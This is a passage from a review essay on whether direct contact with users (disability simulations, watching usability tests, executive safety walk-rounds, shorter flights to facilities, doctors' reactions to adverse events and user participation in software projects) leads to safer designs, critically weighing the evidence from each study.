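Some objections would apply even to a perfectly realistic simulation. According to *Our Stance on Empathic Modeling/Disability Simulations/Immersive Experiences*, a statement by DRES, the University of Illinois's disability office, about 75–80% of the disabled students there have disabilities that other people cannot see, so simulating wheelchair use leaves out most of them. *DM-GY 6053 R9 The Promise of Empathy*, a student's notes on a paper by the design and disability researchers Bennett and Rosner, summarises their more political argument that exercises meant to build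 empathy can push disabled people further away from the design process. A designer who believes they have learned enough from wearing a blindfold has less reason to consult blind people.

Disabled people may also have designed the solution already. In *Biographical Prototypes*, Bennett, Peil and Rosner (2019) quote a woman with arthritis who had the idea for a set of comfortable kitchen tools. The public credited her husband with kindly making them for her, and she expected to "go down in history as having arthritis" instead of being credited with the idea. Empathy exercises are based on the assumption that the designer and the disabled person are different people.

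Defenders of empathic experience design can reply that the method does not require anyone to form a view about disabled people. Johnson and colleagues say the gloves also represent cold and fatigue, and a clock that a sleepy person can set in the dark is useful to almost everybody. The critics' findings and the design findings may both be correct, because the critics measured attitudes and the design experiments counted features. The article on paraplegie.ch also mentions a positive result on attitudes, from a study in which trainee teachers who took part in an empathy activity about disability were later more likely to speak up for disabled pupils.

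The reply holds if designers use the method only to find physical difficulties, such as a knob that is hard to turn in gloves, but not if they use the same fifteen minutes to decide what blind people want. Evaluators scored the Braille controls and open clock faces for originality, and those scores don't show whether a blind person would buy the clock.

One alternative is to let disabled people describe their own lives. In *Building “Design Empathy” among HCI Students for People with Disabilities*, Motahar, Brown and colleagues (2023) propose giving design students a selection of public social media posts by people with disabilities. *DREEM*, a four-step design method, uses blogs, videos and podcasts in a similar way. This mediated exposure could well be more accurate than direct exposure here, because someone who has used a wheelchair for ten years can write about things that a student can't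 learn from an afternoon in a borrowed one.

### Watching users or reading reports

Software companies often run usability tests, in which people try out a program while someone records where they get stuck. Developers can watch the test or read a report afterwards. Usability tests are therefore useful for comparing direct and mediated exposure, since both groups learn about the same users and problems.

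Researchers made this comparison in a case study and a field experiment, and found that each method had its own advantage. Developers who watched the tests gained a rich understanding of the problems and empathy for the users and their work. Reports strongly affected how well developers understood specific problems and helped them deal with those problems systematically. The advantage of watching counts somewhat against the idea that exposure only supplies facts, but an engineer who vividly remembers one problem from a hospital ward still needs a list of the others. The work was exploratory and examined what developers understood, so it cannot show which group would have made the better product.

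Developers may understand a usability problem without fixing it. Usability researchers use the term "downstream utility" for how effectively developers resolve the problems found in a test, and "developer effect" for developers' bias towards fixing problems with particular characteristics. A case study of a digital library investigated both by analysing what happened when its developers fixed a problem or left it alone, using data from usability specialists, the development team, and old and new users. It also examined what makes a reported problem persuasive enough for a developer to fix.

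The developer effect matters a great deal for safety. Suppose that pump engineers who watch a usability test fix twelve problems, while those who read the report fix eight. The four extra fixes may be to badly worded labels that took an afternoon to change, and both groups may have left the confusing alarm tone unfixed because changing it would mean months of fresh testing. Researchers can learn little about safety from a count of fixes unless they also rate how dangerous each problem is.

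The form of a report affects whether developers believe it, at least at first. In *Exploring the value of usability feedback formats* (2009), three developers assessed 40 findings (35 problems and 5 positive comments) in five formats. Before starting work, they preferred redesign proposals, multimedia reports and annotated screenshots to plain lists of problems, and they liked written scenarios least. After some time fixing the problems, their ratings no longer differed significantly. With three developers, only a huge difference would have been significant, but the paper's explanation is reasonable. Developers first have to be convinced that a problem exists, and after that almost any format will do as a reminder.

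Mediated exposure can also change what employees say a company should do. *Thick psychophysiology for empathic design* (2014), a doctoral thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analysed the responses of 143 LEGO employees. Some saw customers' experience as skin conductance data, which measure emotional arousal through tiny changes in sweat, while others received it as a story. In the main skin conductance group, 47% raised the priority of a proposed initiative, compared with 9% in the story group. Among those who said they had responded to the data with empathy, the figure was 75%, though people who already liked the initiative may have been more likely to report empathy. These figures don't show whether the initiative deserved a higher priority, and skin conductance data might be just as persuasive for a bad initiative.

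Other researchers have had developers run the tests themselves instead of just watching. *Integrating Usability Evaluations into the Software Development Process* (Lizano, 2014) describes two obstacles to usability testing, its expense and developers' resistance to hearing that their software is hard to use. To address these, Lizano had developers conduct live tests over a remote connection. These tests took much less time than laboratory tests and found similar problems. Developers also understood usability better and felt more empathy for users, which Lizano attributes to developers unconsciously picking up users' emotions.

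An engineer watching a remote test sees the nurse but not the ward, as in a test room. But a developer can run a remote test in an ordinary working week, while a hospital might take months to arrange a visit.

*Active Involvement of Software Developers in Usability Engineering* describes two small case studies in which developers ran usability tests and then took part in a workshop to redesign the product. The developers reported that this helped them understand the problems, judge how serious they were and fix them. Attitudes to usability work in their organisations also improved. The evidence is self-reported, and the developers may have favoured the new way of working partly because they had spent days on it. They also rated the problems and proposed the solutions themselves, which may have led them to fix more, apart from any effect of meeting users.

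Even accurate knowledge of a user may not lead to a better product. Johnson, Letting and colleagues (2023), in *Empathic Ability vs. User Satisfaction*, randomly paired 14 start-up founders and asked each to design a chair for the other. The founders interviewed their partners, ranked what they thought their partners wanted, and had twenty minutes to build a chair from cardboard, tape and zip ties. Each partner then sat in the chair for thirty seconds. The results suggest that founders who judged their partner's preferences more accurately did not necessarily build a more satisfying chair.

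Fourteen people are far too few to rule out a link, but the materials suggest a reason why there might not be one. A founder who learns that the partner wants a chair that reclines can do very little about it with a cardboard box. Similarly, an engineer may learn on a ward exactly what is wrong with the alarm but be able to do little about it because the hardware has only one speaker and the budget is spent.

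### Effects on attitudes, designs and safety

Most of this research measured only the lower levels of the outcome ladder. The studies that examined design decisions usually did so through sketches, simulations or quick prototypes.

| Exercise | Exposure | Highest level measured | Measure of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis membranes | Mediated, through scripted customers | Design decisions, in a simulation | Reliability and blood cell reactivity, with no significant change |
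| Alarm clocks and litter collectors | Direct, under simulated difficulties | Design decisions, as early concepts | None |
| Tents | Direct, under simulated difficulties | Stated requirements | Comments about safety, which fell from 0.4 to 0.2 per person |
| Disability simulations | Simulated, without disabled people's own accounts | Attitudes and intentions | None |
| Watching tests or reading reports | Direct or mediated | Understanding and empathy | None |
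| Formats for usability reports | Mediated | Attitudes, as ratings of each format | None |
| LEGO customers' experience | Mediated | Stated priorities | None |
| Developers running their own tests | Direct, sometimes by remote link | Attitudes, plus fixes that developers reported | None |
| Cardboard chairs | Direct | Design decisions and user satisfaction | None |

Only two of these exercises recorded anything about safety, and neither found an improvement. None measured harm, and the membrane, which existed only in software, could not have caused any. An inexpensive classroom experiment could do much better. A teacher could randomly assign forty teams either to talk with a nurse or to read a full written account of the same conversation, give every team the same budget, and have safety specialists count the hazards in the finished designs without knowing which teams had met the nurse.

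## Site visits and harmful events in randomised trials and natural experiments

The products in classroom exercises cannot hurt anyone, so researchers who want to know whether exposure prevents harm have to study real workplaces. Some have sent managers to visit the sites they run, or studied events that made such visits easier. Others have followed doctors after a treatment harmed one of their patients. These managers and doctors do not design products, but the studies are less confounded than companies' own accounts of site visits, because some assigned visits at random and others used chance events or airline timetables as an approximation to random assignment.

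### Senior managers on hospital wards

In management by walking around, which began at Hewlett-Packard, managers regularly watch employees at work and ask for their ideas. Many hospitals have adopted a version called safety rounds. Senior executives visit a ward, ask staff what could harm patients and try to get the problems fixed. Advocates expect managers who see a problem where it happens both to understand it better and to be keener to solve it.

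Tucker and Singer (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, describe an early project in which only two of seven hospitals kept up the visits for three years. Staff at those two came to see safety more favourably, but nobody reported the effect at the other five. Tucker and Singer avoided this kind of selection in their own trial by choosing hospitals at random. They drew 92 American hospitals for a survey of safety attitudes, then drew 24 of the 92 to run a programme of visits and kept the other 68 as controls. The programme began in January 2005 and lasted 18 months. In each work area, such as an emergency department or a surgical ward, it followed a cycle of about three months:

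1. Four senior managers, such as the chief executive and the chief nurse, each spent between 30 minutes and two hours watching a different person or process.
2. Senior managers held a meeting in the area where a larger group of staff could talk about safety.
3. Managers and some of the staff listed the problems, sometimes ranked them, and decided what to do.
4. The hospital worked on the problems it had chosen, and managers were supposed to tell staff what had changed.

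The managers then moved on to another area. Hospitals averaged one cycle in each of four areas, so a typical ward had the managers' attention for about three of the 18 months. Managers visited 91% of areas at least once, but only half the areas held the staff meeting. The average area listed 19 problems and acted on 11.

Tucker and Singer asked nurses before and after the programme how much they agreed with four statements, including that patient safety at their hospital was improving. The average rating in the 56 treated areas fell from 3.78 to 3.69 on a five-point scale, while in 138 similar areas at control hospitals it stayed at 3.8. After adjusting for factors such as hospital size and a low starting score, Tucker and Singer estimated that the programme had lowered ratings by 0.17 points relative to the controls. Their earlier working paper, *A Randomized Field Study of a Leadership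 WalkRoundsTM-Based Intervention* (2012), reports this as a 4.5% fall.

The trial is better evidence that the visits failed to help than that they did harm. The margin of error on the 0.17 gap ranges from almost nothing to about a third of a point, and without the adjustments the gap was only about half as large. Also, only about 1,100 nurses answered the first survey and 900 the second, or no more than six per area, so one or two unhappy nurses could change an area's average rating considerably.

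Dropouts also complicate the comparison. Four of the 24 treatment hospitals did not finish, because one closed, one was acquired, and two lost several senior managers. Twenty of the 68 control hospitals did not complete the second survey. The hospitals that dropped out had initial ratings similar to those of the hospitals that stayed, but they may have been about to get worse, and nobody knows how their nurses would have answered 18 months later.

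Tucker and Singer relied on nurses' perceptions because the hospitals refused to share data on safety incidents. They defend this choice by citing other research in which nurses' views of safety correlated with deaths and readmissions. However, the four statements they used were mostly about whether things were getting better, not whether the ward was safe. A nurse who has just heard a list of 19 hazards could easily become more pessimistic about a ward that is slowly becoming safer. Tucker and Singer also looked at clinical results, such as deaths and readmissions, that hospitals began to publish after the study had started, and found nothing significant.

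### Whether unfixed problems caused the fall

Tucker and Singer suspect that the visits raised hopes and then disappointed them. In Harvard School of Public Health's *‘Management by Walking Around’ programs in hospitals may do more harm* (2014), Tucker says the visits can backfire when managers fail to meet the expectations they have created. A safety officer at one of the hospitals said the visits there made staff more aware of problems, which became "a bone of contention" when nothing was done about them.

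Two of the areas illustrate the difference follow-up might make. On one ward, the room where nurses prepared medicines was too small for two people, so patients waited longer for their drugs. Managers watched nurses struggling with the lack of space, talked to them and moved the work to a bigger room. The ward's rating rose from 3.6 to 4.7. In an emergency department at another hospital, a manager spent the whole staff meeting getting people to score problems by priority, which left no time to discuss solutions. The department solved none of its problems, and its rating fell from 4.4 to 3.0.

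Tucker and Singer also compared the treated areas with one another. They had scores for the severity, frequency and ease of solution of problems in only 24 areas, in eight hospitals. Among these, ratings improved more where a larger share of the solved problems were easy enough for the hospital to fix within 30 days. Solving more of the highest-value problems (those with the highest severity multiplied by frequency) made no detectable difference. Across all the treated areas, ratings also improved more where the hospital had made a senior manager responsible for a larger share of the fixes.

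These associations are smaller than Tucker and Singer report. Their regression implies that a 27-percentage-point rise in the share of solved problems that were easy went with a gain of about 0.27 points in ratings, not the full point they give. A full point is the predicted difference between an area where none of the solved problems were easy and one where all of them were. Similarly, a 23-percentage-point rise in the share of problems assigned to senior managers corresponds to about 0.18 points, not 0.79.

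More importantly, nobody assigned these approaches at random. A hospital whose chief executive takes charge of repairs probably has other strengths that nurses notice. The trial also offers little direct support for the idea that inaction caused the fall in ratings, because the share of problems an area acted on had no clear relationship with its ratings. The emergency department whose rating fell most, from 4.3 to 2.0, had listed security cameras, panic buttons and talks with the police as its response to violent patients brought in by officers. The hypothesis that a visit without follow-up can backfire is sensible and fits what staff said in interviews, but the randomised comparison did not test it.

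The results also don't show that visitors should concentrate on easy problems. The areas had already dealt with an average of 88% of their highest-value problems, so there was little variation from which to detect a benefit. Nurses' ratings may also favour quick, visible repairs. Nurses could be more pleased with ten new equipment carts than with a change to the pump setting most likely to kill someone. Tucker and Singer reasonably reply that major accidents often come from small faults that happen to coincide, so removing many small faults might prevent a large accident. Testing that would require the incident data they could not get.

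### Earlier and later studies of safety rounds

An earlier trial found no clear effect in either direction. In *The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes* (2005), Thomas, Sexton and colleagues randomly assigned 11 units of a Houston hospital to receive visits from an executive and 12 to carry on as usual. The executive made three visits, about four weeks apart, of 30 to 60 minutes each. Nurses then rated their unit's safety climate, and Thomas and colleagues converted the ratings to a score out of 100.

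| Comparison after the visits | With visits | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses, by the unit's random assignment | 78.33 | 77.93 | 0.854 |
| Nurses who attended a visit, against nurses in control units who did not | 81.01 | 74.88 | 0.02 |

Thomas and colleagues conclude from the second comparison that the visits improved the attitudes of nurses who took part. But they randomised units, not the nurses within them. The visits took place only during the day, so attendance depended mainly on a nurse's shift, and some nurses may have been too busy or uninterested. The nurses most likely to attend a talk with an executive may already have thought well of the hospital.

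The result for whole units is hard to attribute to a lack of follow-up, because the hospital had acted on 8 of the 12 kinds of problem staff raised by the time it repeated the survey. Thomas and colleagues also asked the staff at each visit to tell two absent colleagues about it, but this had no visible effect on the unit's average. With only 23 units, though, the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

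Tucker and Singer cite two other discouraging results. At a hospital for American military veterans, the safety climate worsened on two units that received visits, while it improved or held steady on two that did not. In England, hospitals that ran a broader safety programme that included visits did no better than control hospitals on a range of measures.

The more favourable studies mostly compare workplaces that differ in other ways. Sexton, Adair and colleagues surveyed staff in 829 work settings at 31 Michigan hospitals for *Providing Feedback Following Leadership Walkrounds is Associated with Better Patient Safety Culture* (2017). They compared the quarter of settings where the most staff reported hearing what changed after a visit with the quarter where the fewest did. The settings with more feedback scored higher on every measure of safety culture, with a Cohen's d between 0.34 and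 0.84. The differences are substantial, but the same employees reported the feedback and rated the culture, and contented employees may be more likely to remember feedback. Sexton and colleagues leave open whether feedback improves a workplace or good workplaces give more feedback.

Singer (2018), who had run the disappointing trial with Tucker, takes up that question in an editorial, *Successfully implementing Safety WalkRounds*. Singer warns executives not to expect feedback alone to make visits work, since it may only be a sign that a hospital runs its visits well. Singer thinks good visits also need executives who listen and take personal responsibility for changes, a system for tracking each problem, and a role for middle managers, who may otherwise resent their bosses bypassing them. This list is based on research and anecdotes from more than a decade of safety rounds, and no trial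 has compared visits with and without these features.

It is also hard to identify a cause in the newest study. Almohanna and Alharbi (2026), in *Changes in Patient Safety Culture Alongside Leadership WalkRounds in Shaqra General Hospital*, report that the average share of favourable answers to a safety survey at a Saudi hospital rose from 69% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. Formal visits began in January 2025. But the study had no control group, and the hospital had also gone through accreditation and run another programme to reduce harm. The share of staff who answered the survey also rose, from 37% to 68%. Staff filed 1,954 incident reports in 2025, up from 1,633 in 2023, which could mean that there were more accidents or that staff were more honest about reporting them.

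### Shorter flights from headquarters

*When the Boss Comes to Town* (Heese and Pérez Cavazos, 2020) uses regulators' penalties to study visits from headquarters to facilities such as factories, mines and warehouses. These penalties provide a record of misconduct that does not depend on a company's willingness to share its data. Heese and Pérez Cavazos looked at what happened after changes in airline routes shortened the journey to a facility, because such changes usually have nothing to do with how safe the facility is. Simply comparing facilities that managers visit more and less often would be misleading, since managers may go most often to the ones in trouble.

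In a summary for the magazine Strategic Finance, they explain that they counted a journey as shorter when it took at least two hours less each way. Their example is a company with headquarters in Philadelphia and a facility in Portland, Oregon. Managers had to change planes in Denver until 2006, when US Airways began flying direct and saved them two hours. If penalties at the Portland facility then fell, the cause might have been something other than visits, so the researchers made two further comparisons over the same years.

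| Comparison group | Alternative explanation it addresses |
|---|---|
| The same company's facilities outside Portland | Something changed across the whole company, such as its safety policy |
| Portland facilities of companies based outside Philadelphia | Something changed in Portland, such as the local economy or the strictness of inspectors |

If penalties fell at the Portland facility but not in either comparison group, the most likely cause is something specific to the link between the two cities, though not necessarily the flight itself. Airlines open routes where they expect business to grow, and a company expanding in Portland might give its facility there more attention even without a new flight.

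On average, a shorter journey reduced a facility's penalties by 23.4% but its number of violations by only 2%. Heese and Pérez Cavazos infer that managers concentrated on preventing the most expensive violations. The analysis needed a very large sample because recorded violations are rare. Only about 2.5% of the 423,599 facilities had one between 2000 and 2017.

Heese and Pérez Cavazos had no data on actual visits, so they inferred from easier travel that managers went more often. The same flight could have carried auditors, engineers or lawyers to Portland, or brought the Portland manager to headquarters for training. If few managers used a new route, the effect of an actual visit could be much larger than 23.4%. If most of the extra passengers were specialists, the effect might have little to do with managers seeing the site.

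The outcome also covers only violations that a regulator found and penalised. Penalties could fall because a visiting manager got a dangerous machine repaired, or because the manager taught staff to hide it from the inspector. Workplace safety and health offences made up 73.5% of violations but 12% of the penalty money, while environmental offences made up 10.1% of violations and 59.2% of the money. A large fall in total penalties could therefore come mainly from less pollution or smaller pollution settlements, with hardly any change in how many workers got hurt.

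Visits reduced misconduct mainly at companies with weak internal controls, which implies that good systems for catching misconduct can partly replace a visit. Broadband internet reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it, so direct exposure seems to remain useful, though less so, when mediated exposure improves. Visits increased misconduct where a company put its facilities under strong pressure to perform. Heese and Pérez Cavazos mention Jack Welch, who as head of General Electric made surprise visits and had a policy of firing the lowest-performing 10% of staff. A local manager who expects that kind of visitor has a reason to cut corners beforehand.

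### Why the hospital and flight-route results differ

The two sets of results may be compatible because the studies measured different things. Tucker and Singer asked the people who received the visits whether their hospital was improving, while Heese and Pérez Cavazos counted the violations that regulators charged. Staff may dislike a headquarters manager who makes them follow the rules, and nurses may enjoy meetings with a chief executive that change nothing. Anything else that might reconcile the results is conjecture, since no study has varied the possible causes separately.

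One possible explanation is that visitors differed in their authority and their reasons for using it. Hospital chief executives have plenty of power, but in the trial they were carrying out a programme that researchers had designed, and they could hand problems to a committee. Managers from headquarters may have chosen to travel because they were responsible for solving a costly problem. The association between senior managers' responsibility and nurses' ratings fits this explanation, although other features of those hospitals could have produced the association.

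Follow-up may also matter. In the hospital programme, managers gave most areas a single cycle of attention. An airline route usually stays open, so a manager who finds a problem can return later to check whether it has been fixed. Staff who expect a second visit have more reason to fix problems. Heese and Pérez Cavazos did not observe what managers did after their visits, so this too is a guess.

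Another possible explanation is that visits mainly increase whatever the visitor cares about and can easily check. Martinez-Jerez, Casas-Arce and Moran (2019), in *Motivating through Managing by Walking Around*, ran an experiment at a Latin American bank that varied when a senior manager visited its branches. Sales productivity rose by about 10% around the visits. Sales and penalties are easier to count than a nurse's confidence that a ward is becoming safer. If this explanation is right, a visit from someone who mostly cares about a launch date could make a product less safe.

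### Doctors who have just seen a treatment do harm

Managers on site visits usually see an ordinary day, whereas doctors sometimes see their own decisions harm a patient, which is about as direct as exposure gets. Researchers can treat rare complications as natural experiments because their timing is largely random and the doctors' later decisions are recorded.

*Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Choudhry and colleagues, 2006) studied 530 doctors in Ontario who had a patient admitted to hospital with a major bleed while taking warfarin. Warfarin is a blood thinner that prevents many of the strokes that atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, can cause, but it sometimes causes serious bleeding. The study compared the patients each doctor treated in the 90 days before the bleed with those the same doctor treated in the 90 days after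 it, so differences between doctors in temperament or training could not explain the result.

After the bleed, the odds that a doctor would prescribe warfarin to another patient with atrial fibrillation were 21% lower. For a doctor who had been prescribing it to 60 of every 100 such patients, this would mean about 54. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from a 38% fall in the odds to no change. Prescriptions of ACE inhibitors, heart drugs that the bleed gave doctors no reason to avoid, did not change significantly, so a general change in prescribing habits is less likely to explain the fall.

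By contrast, when a patient who was not taking warfarin had a stroke, the doctor did not become significantly more likely to prescribe it to others. One explanation for the asymmetry is that doctors feel more responsible for a bleed caused by their prescription than for a stroke that a prescription might have prevented. The data do not measure how doctors felt, so they cannot confirm this explanation.

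This can make decisions worse. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 untreated patients have a stroke in a year, and that warfarin would prevent 30 of those strokes but cause 10 serious bleeds. A doctor who treats 100 such patients should expect about one bleed a year, so one bleed is no evidence that the drug is more dangerous than the doctor thought. If the doctor reacts by withholding warfarin from the next 100 patients, there will be about one fewer bleed and three more strokes a year. The doctor may never connect those strokes with the decision, because untreated patients often have strokes anyway.

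In *Heuristics in the delivery room*, Singh (2021) found a similar reaction among doctors delivering babies, using records of about 86,000 deliveries. After a complication with one method, vaginal birth or caesarean section, doctors became more likely to use the other for their next patient, even though one patient's complication is almost no guide to what the next patient needs. Greater caution alone would not explain this pattern, because we would expect it to move doctors towards the same method each time.

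Reacting to a single case can be reasonable. A doctor with little experience of an operation may learn from a complication that their technique is poor, and one who had been giving warfarin to frail patients with a high risk of bleeding may have been right to stop. Choudhry and colleagues adjusted for patients' known risks but could not judge whether each later decision was correct. The reaction is harmful on average when doctors have been making roughly the right choice, based on results from thousands of patients, and then give one more result extra weight because they saw it happen. The reaction differs from the identifiable-victim effect because the doctor caused the harm as well as seeing it.

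### What carries over to engineers

The size of the effects on nurses' ratings, penalties or prescriptions can't be used to estimate how much a pump company would gain from sending its engineers to a ward, because managers and doctors make different kinds of decisions from design engineers. A hospital executive who finds a cramped medicine room can order a change to that room, while an engineer who finds a confusing alarm has to change a product that thousands of wards use. A doctor makes the same choice many times a year and can choose differently for the next patient, but an engineer may choose an alarm only once in five years.

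The doctors' mistake suggests what an engineer should ask after seeing something go wrong. Suppose a pump stops whenever its sensor detects air in the tube, and an engineer watches it stop for a bubble too small to matter, leaving a very sick patient without a drug for several minutes. If the company had already weighed false stops against the danger of air reaching a patient's bloodstream, one more false stop, like the warfarin bleed, is not by itself a reason to change course and make the sensor less sensitive. The engineer should first check how often false stops happen, and should remember that a visitor doesn't see the patients whom the sensor protected.

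Seeing a kinked tube set off the same alarm as an empty drug bag is different, because it may reveal a cause of harm that the company's figures never included. In a similar case at one of Tucker and Singer's hospitals, a nurse almost gave the wrong medicine because a dispensing cabinet held two similar drugs next to each other. The nurse told the chief nurse, and a pharmacist immediately came up and changed the drawer. The danger was clear without a statistical study, and separating the drugs had little obvious downside.

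Changes to equipment also look promising as lasting fixes. At the Saudi hospital that Almohanna and Alharbi studied, the patient safety department graded 51 of the actions that followed the visits, giving the highest grade to changes in the system and the lowest to actions that depend on staff remembering their training. Only 12 received the highest grade, and 10 of those involved equipment or the physical surroundings. The grades reflect how robust a fix should be in principle, since nobody measured whether it prevented an accident. But they suggest that being able to redesign a pump, rather than just remind nurses to check a tube, gives engineers an advantage over most hospital managers.

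## User participation measured across many development projects

User participation means bringing the people who will use a product into the project that develops it, so that they share in the design decisions. Engineers who only visit users still make those decisions themselves. Most of the statistics on participation come from business software, because companies run enough software projects for researchers to compare dozens of them. This research is extensive, but few of the studies are experiments and almost none measure safety.

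### Typesetters and cardboard computers

Participatory design began as an attempt to give workers a say over the machines they would have to use, as well as to inform the designers. By the early 1980s, Scandinavian newspapers were replacing the tools of skilled typesetters with computers. Unions could bargain over which system an employer bought, but the suppliers had already decided how people would work with it. In 1981, the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union and researchers in Sweden and Denmark started the UTOPIA project to design an alternative newspaper layout system that would build on typesetters' skills instead of replacing them.

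In the UTOPIA project, the typesetters could not tell from a technical description whether a system would suit them, and the researchers did not know how to make up a page. So they built mock-ups out of plywood, paper and cardboard, and the typesetters acted out their work on them. One was an empty box with "desktop laser printer" written on it. When a typesetter reached for a tool that wasn't there, this revealed a gap in the design that might not have come up in an interview. The commercial system that grew out of the project never sold well, and UTOPIA is now better known for its methods than for its product.

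### What the reviews counted

Later researchers looked for benefits of user participation in ordinary companies. *Understanding the Influence of User Participation and Involvement on System Success* (Abelein and Paech, 2013) collected correlations from 86 studies. A correlation measures how closely two things go together, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. A shorter article on the same data, *Does Involving Users in Software Development Really Influence System Success?* (Abelein, Sharp and Paech, 2013), found that 123 of 133 correlations with some measure of success, or 92%, were positive.

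That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the review counted positive and negative results without averaging their sizes and left out every correlation that was not statistically significant. If 15 studies had found a significant benefit and 85 had found no significant effect, the count would have been 100% positive. The imbalance is still some evidence that participation helps, because if it made no difference, chance should produce about as many significant negative results as positive ones. But journals may also be more willing to publish positive results, which would skew the count.

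Of the 133 correlations, 58 concerned attitudes and beliefs, such as how important users felt the system was to them personally. The other 75 concerned how the project was run, mostly whether users took part in it or talked to the developers. Those 75 divide as follows:

| Measure of success | What it covers | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | How favourably users regard the system | 31 | 1 |
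| System quality | Reliability, usability, security and similar features | 16 | 0 |
| Time and budget | Whether the project ran efficiently | 8 | 3 |
| System use | How often people use the system | 8 | 0 |
| Data quality | Whether the system's data are accurate, consistent and available | 6 | 1 |
| Ease of use | How little effort users expect it to take | 1 | 0 |

None of the six measures includes accidents, and user satisfaction is a poor guide to safety. A nurse who spent six months helping to design a pump's menu has reasons to like it that a nurse on another ward doesn't, and neither nurse's opinion would show that patients get the right dose. System quality is more closely related to safety, but it combines reliability with flexibility and users' general impressions.

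Two earlier meta-analyses found a modest relationship. He and King combined 82 studies and concluded that participation was "minimally-to-moderately beneficial", affecting attitudes and behaviour more than productivity. They suspect that even the effect on attitudes may largely reflect how heavily academics and consultants have promoted participation. Hwang and Thorn (1999), in *The effect of user engagement on system success*, combined 25 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between user engagement and several measures of success, including system quality and use.

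By a common convention, a moderate correlation is about 0.3. At that size, user participation would account for 9% of the variation in success between projects. About 60 of 100 projects with above-average participation would have above-average success, compared with about 40 of 100 with below-average participation. A company could notice that difference over many projects, but it could use participation to predict very little about the next one. Results vary widely between studies. For time and budget, the correlations ranged from −0.47 to 0.51, so anywhere from 34 to 67 of 100 high-participation projects would do better than average.

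These correlations are also open to confounding, since a manager who can spare nurses for design meetings probably has a generous budget as well.

### Managers' best and worst projects

Comparing projects within the same company can reduce this problem. Keil and Carmel (1995), in *Customer-Developer Links in Software Development*, visited 17 companies and asked a manager at each to choose one relatively successful project and one relatively unsuccessful one. They counted the "links" in each project, meaning ways for customers and developers to exchange information, such as interviews, prototypes, support lines and trade shows. Fourteen companies supplied a complete pair. The more successful projects averaged 5.4 links and the less successful ones 3.2, and the more successful project had more links in 11 of the 14 pairs. Ten of the 14 less successful projects had at most one direct link, in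 which developers dealt with customers without a go-between.

However, the managers chose the projects, defined success themselves and described the links after they knew how each project had turned out. Keil and Carmel left the managers' ratings of the links out of their analysis because managers tended to give lower ratings to links in less successful projects. Hindsight could also have led managers to forget some of the links in projects that went badly, which would exaggerate the difference between 5.4 and 3.2.

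Managers of successful projects didn't always rate direct contact highest either. Those whose software was written for one organisation gave their highest rating to workshops that brought customers and developers together. But those whose software was sold to many customers gave theirs to telephone support lines, through which developers hear about problems second hand. At two of these companies, the support staff were in constant contact with the developers, who treated them almost as part of the team. Indirect exposure may therefore work well when the intermediary knows the product and the engineers trust them.

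### Projects that ran worse with users on the team

The correlation of −0.47 comes from *Don't underestimate the problems of user centredness in software development projects* (1996), by Heinbokel, Sonnentag and colleagues. They were sceptical of the existing evidence, partly because many early participatory projects were small, publicly funded and not meant to produce software for sale. They followed 29 commercial projects in Germany and German-speaking Switzerland. Eight had a user representative on the team, eleven had regular contact with users but no representative, and ten had little contact.

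Six to twelve months after the first interviews, team members rated how their project had gone. Projects with more participation had lower overall success, with a correlation of −0.47. They were also less innovative, flexible and effective as teams, with correlations between −0.40 and −0.45. The ratings of overall success covered only 25 projects, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.7. Participation may tie up a project's resources, as Abelein and Paech suggest, but its correlation with meeting deadlines and budgets was weaker, at −0.31, and not statistically significant.

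Developers may simply dislike having users around and rate their projects lower because of it. Heinbokel and colleagues reply that a shared prejudice should also have shown up in the first round, when participation had no significant relationship with any rating. This is only partly convincing, because they did not ask about overall success until the second round, and a dislike can grow over a year of meetings. Their stronger reply is that teams that complained of wasted time were less likely to have finished by the second round, so the ratings had some connection with how the projects went.

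Nearly 70% of the user representatives had taken part from the early phases, which makes it less likely that they were called in to rescue projects already in trouble. Participation was also not associated with larger teams, which might have explained the difficulties.

Heinbokel and colleagues therefore think participation causes real problems, and their interviews suggest how. As projects went on, users developed more ambitious ideas and asked for changes that were by then hard to make. In one project, users demanded a new kind of interface because they had just seen it in another program. In another, a user representative asked for changes just before testing began. Some users had little reason to help because they feared losing their jobs to the software.

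Heinbokel and colleagues did not ask users about the software, so these findings do not show that it was worse for them. The researchers accept that participation may be harder on developers and still better for users. A nurse who asks for a different alarm tone on a pump a week before testing will disrupt the project but may be right. The request is also risky, because a hurried change can introduce a new fault.

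*User Participation in Software Development Projects*, a larger study, found a different pattern across 117 projects at one large manufacturer. It measured participation by the hours that users recorded on time sheets. In the 72 projects that developed new software, developers were more satisfied when users participated more, but users' satisfaction had no significant relationship with participation. In the 45 projects that maintained existing software, both groups were most satisfied when users participated a moderate amount. These results make it less likely that developers generally resent users, but they give little support to the idea that participation makes users more satisfied.

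Abelein and colleagues point out that only one of the six studies with negative results was less than ten years old. Software teams now often work in short cycles, which should make late requests easier to accommodate. This would be a good reason to discount older results, both positive and negative. Abelein and Paech excluded papers more than 15 years old from their review of participation methods because software development had changed so much, but they kept surveys from the 1980s in their count of correlations.

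### A randomised trial with patients in Quebec

The cleanest evidence that participation can change a decision comes from health care. Boivin, Lehoux and colleagues (2014) ran a randomised trial in six communities in a region of Quebec, described in *Involving patients in setting priorities for healthcare improvement*. The regional health authority required each community to set priorities for improving chronic disease care, which it could choose from a list of 37 quality measures. The choices had consequences because the authority wrote them into each community's accountability contract.

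The trial involved 83 patients and 89 professionals, such as nurses, doctors and managers:

1. Patients in all six communities spent a day discussing their experiences and voted for the five measures they considered most important.
2. Boivin and colleagues randomly assigned three communities to involve patients in the decision and three to leave it to professionals.
3. In the first three, professionals saw the patients' votes and then spent two days with five or six patients agreeing on priorities.
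4. In the other three, professionals spent two days deliberating among themselves without seeing the votes.

The correlation between patients' and professionals' priorities rose from 0.27 to 0.69 in the communities that involved patients, and from 0.18 to 0.19 in the others. Some of the larger rise is unsurprising, since people who negotiate for two days usually agree more than people who never meet.

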